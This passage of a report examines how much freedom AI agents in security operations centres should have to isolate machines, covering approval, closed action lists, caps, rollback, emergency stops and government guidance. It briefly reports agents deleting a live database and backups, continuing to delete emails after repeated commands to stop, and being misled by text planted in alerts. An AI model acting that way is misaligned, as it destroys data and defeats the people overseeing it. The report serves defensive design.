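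Organisations should be careful about treating a long run of approvals as proof that an agent should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a SOC's analysts approved 500 isolations in a row, the SOC would still need to check how many of those isolations were right.

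Letting an agent act while a person watches avoids the approval queue, but the person may not have time to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents involving AI agents of all kinds. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent kept deleting a user's emails after repeated commands to stop. Giving a person the ability to undo an isolation afterwards is more useful than relying on them to interrupt it.

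### When is approval worth the wait?

Approval helps most when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. The analysts in Bono's trial had no inside knowledge of the emails, and they did no better than chance at rejecting false alarms. The SOC manager who warned about skipped reviews also described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because they were large, encrypted and ran in the middle of the night. Anyone who knew the backup schedule could have rejected those alerts in seconds. A request to isolate the payment server should therefore go to someone who knows about planned migrations or can phone the payment team, even if that person is not a security expert.

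Human approval adds little except delay when the reviewer reads only the agent's summary, since text planted by an attacker may have distorted it. Approval also achieves little when the attack will be over before the reviewer decides, as with an account thief who needs less than five minutes.

Even a weak check can be worth waiting for. With the invented costs used earlier, the agent should wait for a perfect reviewer before shutting down the payment server unless the chance of an attack is above 71%. With a reviewer who stopped only 46% of wrong shutdowns, as in Bono's trial, that threshold would fall to 53%, so the agent should still ask in many doubtful cases. For the employee's laptop, even a perfect reviewer would be worth waiting for only if the chance of an attack was below 1%.

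## Which actions can be delegated now, and under what technical limits?

Security software already isolates laptops and locks accounts without waiting for human approval. Most of it works more like a playbook than an AI agent, because a detection triggers an action that the vendor chose in advance. Its track record is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that choose their own actions. But an agent that isolates a computer usually does so through the same software, so it needs many of the same limits.

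### What already runs without approval

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature cuts off computers and accounts during an attack. Microsoft Entra ID Protection instead scores the risk of each sign-in and each account, and can challenge or block the user.

| | Attack disruption | Entra ID Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of an intruder at work | A risk score above a level the customer sets |
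| Evidence | Usually alerts from several Microsoft products | Signals such as an unfamiliar location or a leaked password |
| Actions | Contain a computer, account or address; disable an account | Demand a second proof of identity or a new password; block the sign-in |
| Exclusions | Groups of computers set to "no automated response" | Accounts left out of the policy, such as emergency ones |
| Reversal | A person releases the computer or account | The user passes the check, or an administrator clears the risk |

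Attack disruption is on by default, according to Appel's *Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft 365 XDR*. Microsoft explains that the version for small businesses acts as soon as it detects a human-operated attack on a computer, meaning one that an intruder directs step by step. Appel's *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR* adds that the software compares alerts from several products to avoid acting on a false positive. In the laptop case, the identity service might report the foreign login and the EDR software might report the connection to the payment server, but the holidaymaker would set off both alerts, so comparing them might not prevent a false positive.

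Microsoft warns that some of the feature's detections work only if the customer has deployed the product that supplies the signal. To cover mailboxes, customers must also log MailItemsAccessed events, the records that exposed the 2023 email theft.

Containing a computer blocks all traffic to and from it, according to Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption*. This works even on a computer without Defender, because computers running Defender block traffic to and from it. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that Microsoft has added a more selective form of containment for critical machines, based on each machine's role.

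Customers sort their computers into groups and choose how much automation each group gets. Microsoft says that attack disruption still contains computers on the "semi" setting without approval, although the name suggests that a person must approve every action. Only "no automated response" excludes computers from attack disruption, and Microsoft recommends it for only a few devices. A hospital that wanted to approve every isolation could easily choose "semi" by mistake.

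An analyst reverses a containment by clicking on the computer or account and releasing it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Other software can undo a containment by accident. For example, some companies run a script that regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees, which could give an attacker back an account that Defender had just disabled.

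Entra ID Protection can greatly reduce the harm from false alarms by asking the user for proof of identity. A legitimate user who is travelling can pass the check in seconds with a phone, while a thief who has only the password fails it, so the organisation can demand proof even on slight suspicion. The check doesn't stop a thief who has taken over a signed-in session, and a faulty signal can still lock out many people at once, as Entra's false alerts about leaked credentials did in April 2025.

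Microsoft says that attack disruption has a high signal-to-noise ratio, but that is the vendor's own assessment, not an error rate. A customer can get a more useful figure by listing its automatic containments with Microsoft's queries and counting how many its analysts later judged to be mistakes. This count would miss mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Restricting what an agent can request

Suppose text planted by an attacker leads an agent to try to delete the payment server's backups. If the agent can write any command and has the necessary password, no technical control stops it. If the agent is restricted to a short, closed list of actions, it can only choose an action from the list and name a target, and ordinary software writes the command.

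*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose AI agent can ask to block an address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable an account, or run a script prepared by the organisation. The software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form, then that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could add a second command. The list of actions still has to be chosen carefully, because deleting a file may be permanent and a prepared script can do anything its author wrote into it.

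In a live test, the agent proposed 41 actions in response to 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. For the password-guessing attack, all 36 proposals were to block the attacker's address, which was correct. For an attack that opened a remote command line, the agent proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, in a form that the target check would have rejected. For an attack that used a valid account, the agent proposed blocking the attacker's address four times but never proposed disabling the account.

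Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the closed list kept that last error contained, but blocking an address was on the list, so the software would have allowed the block. In the laptop case, the thief could sign in again from another address. All 41 actions were waiting for a person's approval and none ran, so the test shows what the agent would ask for but not what happens when the system acts.

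The system also has a filter that checks each alert for planted instructions before the main model reads it. The filter raised the share of 200 hostile inputs detected from 25.0% to 94.5%, but it also raised the median time per input from 0.3 to 14 seconds. With the filter, the system wrongly blocked 1 of 1,000 harmless log lines. Three of the four researchers work for Clone Systems, a security company, so these are partly a vendor's own figures.

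The improvement is real, but 94.5% is probably too optimistic for a SOC. The researchers took all the hostile inputs from standard collections of harmful requests, inserted them into log lines and sometimes disguised them. Such requests look out of place in a log. An attacker hiding the theft of payment records would write something that belonged there, such as a note about a scheduled migration. OpenSec's agents were most vulnerable to this kind of plausible text.

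Blocking a prompt injection also keeps the main model from reading the alert that contains it. If the blocked alert then drops out of the queue, an attacker can hide an intrusion by putting an obvious injection in the alert. Blocked alerts should go straight to an analyst.

*PocketAgents* provides better evidence about agents that act, because its agents blocked traffic on a simulated company network. In each of 18 trials, an agent looked for either the attacker's control channel or stolen data leaving the network. In 13 trials, the agent blocked the attacker 26 to 76 seconds after starting, and the attacker got no further than the first machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker took over seven machines and stole four files.

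The agent decided that it couldn't confirm an attack in only one of those five failures. In the other four, it analysed the traffic but didn't finish with a report in the required format, so the software did nothing. One agent had written eight such reports along the way but left out the last one. Doing nothing without a correctly formatted report is safe when the danger is a wrong action, but it lets an attack in progress continue. Better models reduce this problem. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, while GPT-4o mini succeeded in two of six.

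Every block hit the right target. In one trial, the same outside machine was receiving both the attacker's traffic and the company's own monitoring data, and the agent blocked only the attacker's channel. However, no agent requested a forbidden action, so the trials didn't test whether the software would stop one. The software also didn't check that each target appeared in the telemetry; the researchers confirmed this only after the trials. Because every trial contained an attack, the results can't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic.

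Another 18 planned trials never reached an agent. For two of the three models involved, the provider no longer recognised the model's name, and for the third it rejected a setting. A SOC's agent could stop working for the same reasons, perhaps without anyone noticing until the next attack.

### Rules the model can't change

Besides limiting an agent to a closed list of actions, a system can use fixed rules to determine when each action may run. SOCpilot's rule checker applied such rules to approvals. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for school and university networks in which the model only writes advice for the administrator. An ordinary program rates each alert and chooses the playbook before the model sees it. High-risk alerts can lead to an immediate block if the organisation's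 policy permits it, medium-risk alerts wait for approval, and low-risk alerts go on a watchlist.

The researchers also tested whether the model's advice was useful. On ten invented cases, each run three times, the rules and prepared reference notes met every automatic quality criterion in all 30 runs. Adding a small language model reduced that to 18 runs and made each analysis about 38 seconds longer. The model was tiny by current standards and the rules already covered every case, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would handle an unfamiliar attack. But it is a good reason to keep using a playbook where one already works.

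### Limiting the damage from a permitted action

A list of protected systems guards against an agent acting on a critical machine when it is confident but wrong. Huynh and colleagues check their list when an alert arrives and again just before acting, so a server added to the list in between is still protected. The checks passed all 12 tests, though these used simulated alerts on a single computer. The list must also include shared addresses, because hundreds of students may reach the internet through one address, and blocking it would cut them all off.

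Capping the number of actions an agent may take limits the damage from mistakes that affect many machines at once. If a harmless update makes all 10,000 of a company's laptops look infected at two in the morning, an agent that may isolate only 20 an hour will have taken 120 offline by eight, when staff arrive. But if ransomware reaches 500 laptops within an hour, the same cap leaves 480 of them connected. The agent should page someone as soon as it reaches the cap, and the organisation could set a higher cap for when the agent finds evidence that a harmless update is unlikely to produce, such as files becoming unreadable on many machines.

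An attacker can also provoke the same action repeatedly. Koutidis and colleagues include a waiting period before the software can act on the same target again for the same reason. This would stop an attacker from making the software take the payment server offline every few minutes.

Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices. Huynh and colleagues' firewall blocks end after a set time unless someone removes them sooner. Expiry works better for blocking an outside IP address, which may belong to someone else a week later, than for isolating a compromised laptop. If the isolation expires before anyone investigates, the attacker can get back in.

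Rollback means undoing an action, and it can fail like any other operation. Huynh and colleagues considered a crash partway through adding a firewall block. When the software restarts, it checks whether the firewall rule exists instead of running the playbook again, and if it can't tell, it leaves the case to a person. This procedure worked in both tests. *SENTINEL-RL* describes a more ambitious rule that requires the agent to write an undo script for every action it proposes. An untested script is weak protection, especially if it has to reach a machine that the agent has just disconnected.

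An organisation can also simulate an action before taking it. SENTINEL-RL is designed to try each containment action on a copy of the network, which should reveal, for example, that a machine is the only DNS server. A copy based on recent traffic could still miss a payroll server that runs once a month. Huynh and colleagues' system has a simpler dry-run mode, which goes through the response without changing the firewall. A SOC could run an agent this way for a month and compare its choices with what analysts later found, to measure the agent's error rate on the SOC's own network without disconnecting anyone.

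The last resort is an emergency stop. SENTINEL-RL's design includes a switch that returns the whole system to simple rule-based logging in under a minute. The switch should work from an account and a network that the agent can't cut off, because agents in the live exercises described earlier locked themselves out of machines they were defending. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so someone still has to release the laptops.

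SENTINEL-RL tested none of these safeguards. It measured how well the system recognised intrusions in recorded logins (91% of its "attack" verdicts were correct, and it found 87% of the attacks) and how quickly a recommendation reached the analyst's screen (a median of 6.3 seconds). The trained part of the system can only look things up or deliver a verdict, so it can't contain an attack. The paper also contradicts itself about approval. One passage allows reversible containment once a second AI agent has checked it, while another requires a person to click to approve any change to the infrastructure.

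### When "reversible" isn't reversible

SENTINEL-RL classifies disconnecting a computer as a high-stakes, irreversible action that needs approval. Defender contains computers automatically and lets an analyst release them with a click. Both positions make sense, because an analyst can reconnect a computer but can't recover the time lost while it was disconnected.

The harm from the lost time depends on the machine. The laptop's owner may have to finish a report the next day. A shop whose payment server is down for four hours loses some customers for good, although others will come back later. In a hospital, a doctor who can't see a patient's records may prescribe a wrong dose, and restoring access an hour later doesn't undo that.

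Fast restoration still helps a great deal. The earlier 71% threshold for the payment server was based on a four-hour outage that cost $450,000 in sales and $50,000 in repairs. If a tested procedure restored the server after ten minutes with no repairs, the mistake would cost about $19,000 and the threshold would fall to about 9%.

This suggests a compromise between acting alone and waiting, in which the agent could isolate the server for ten minutes and page the payment team, who would decide before the isolation expired whether to extend it. This works only if someone answers in time and the server returns to normal service when the isolation ends. Railway's outage lasted for hours after Google restored its account, so an organisation would need to rehearse the restoration before relying on the ten-minute figure.

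### What official guidance recommends

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the most direct official advice on AI agents, advises organisations, as a general rule, to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It covers all AI agents, not just those in SOCs. Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

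Read strictly, that would bar an agent from isolating a payment server and perhaps even a laptop. Under the detailed advice, which is less restrictive, organisations should classify each action by its likely impact and reversibility, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions such as system resets. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. ASD's ACSC also recommends most of the limits described above, including lists of forbidden actions, rate limits and rollback, and says agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions.

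Two of the recommendations fit security response less well than other work. The first is that an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person by default. This is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but not for one responding to a theft in progress when nobody is on duty. The second is to have several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, which adds little protection if they all run on the same model.

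*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2025), which covers conventional automated response, warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. It describes SOAR platforms as usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an experienced security team or have only just set up a SIEM. Yet an organisation with nobody on duty at night has the most to gain from automatic response. Microsoft nevertheless sells attack disruption to small businesses, and does most of the configuration itself.

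NIST's incident response guidance, as described earlier, already suggests configuring tools to quarantine malware and isolate computers automatically. NIST's advice on using AI for this is less complete. The *Cyber AI Profile*, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, has a part on AI-enabled defence, and NIST's slides on it list automated incident response among the opportunities. The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, read the draft as telling organisations to name a human owner for an AI system's actions and to define who approves its defensive ones. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of the profile as of early December 2026. A separate draft, on attacks against agents and ways to reduce them, is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

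The newest American document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), covers agents that break the limits set on them. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test what US agencies now call "super intelligence" agents. The three agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and checking that containment works before letting the agent resume.

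Under this guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's action as an incident of this type only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. A SOC agent that isolated a protected server against its operator's rules could qualify. The definition excludes an agent that obeys text planted by an attacker, and one that isolates a healthy laptop it was allowed to isolate. A SOC needs its own procedure for those cases, which are probably more common.

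### Setting limits for the laptop and the payment server

The table shows one way to apply these limits to the night's alert. The numbers are examples, and an organisation should set its own.

| | Employee's laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval | Isolate it; end the account's sessions | Block the laptop's connection to it |
| With approval | Wipe or rebuild it | Isolate it, shut it down or restore it |
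| Protected machines | Laptops of technicians and security staff on duty | The server and the systems it needs to run |
| Cap | 20 isolations an hour, then page someone | 5 blocked connections an hour, then page someone |
| Expiry | None until a person has looked | 4 hours, unless someone extends the block |
| Test beforehand | Release one laptop of each type | Remove a block; rehearse a full restoration |

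The most useful entry is the narrow block in the payment server's column. The thief reached the server through the laptop, so blocking the connection between them protects the server without stopping anyone else's payments. If a mistaken block costs $200 and a correct one prevents 80% of the $200,000 loss, the block is worth making whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. Shutting down the whole server makes sense only if the thief has another way in, and finding that out takes an investigation.

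None of these limits helps when the agent misses the attack and closes the alert, which was the main problem in Canale's simulation. A SOC should therefore limit which alerts its agent may close as carefully as it limits which machines the agent may isolate.

The limits also don't stop the agent from acting on the wrong target if that target is permitted. An agent that mistakes a holidaymaker for a thief can still isolate their laptop, because that action is on the list, under the cap and easy to undo. The agent will sometimes make this mistake, and the organisation has to accept that if it wants the agent to stop real thieves.

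A protected list can help an attacker. An attacker who learns that the agent never isolates the payment server has good reason to operate from there, because every response there must wait for a person. The machines on the list therefore need the closest monitoring and someone on call at all hours.
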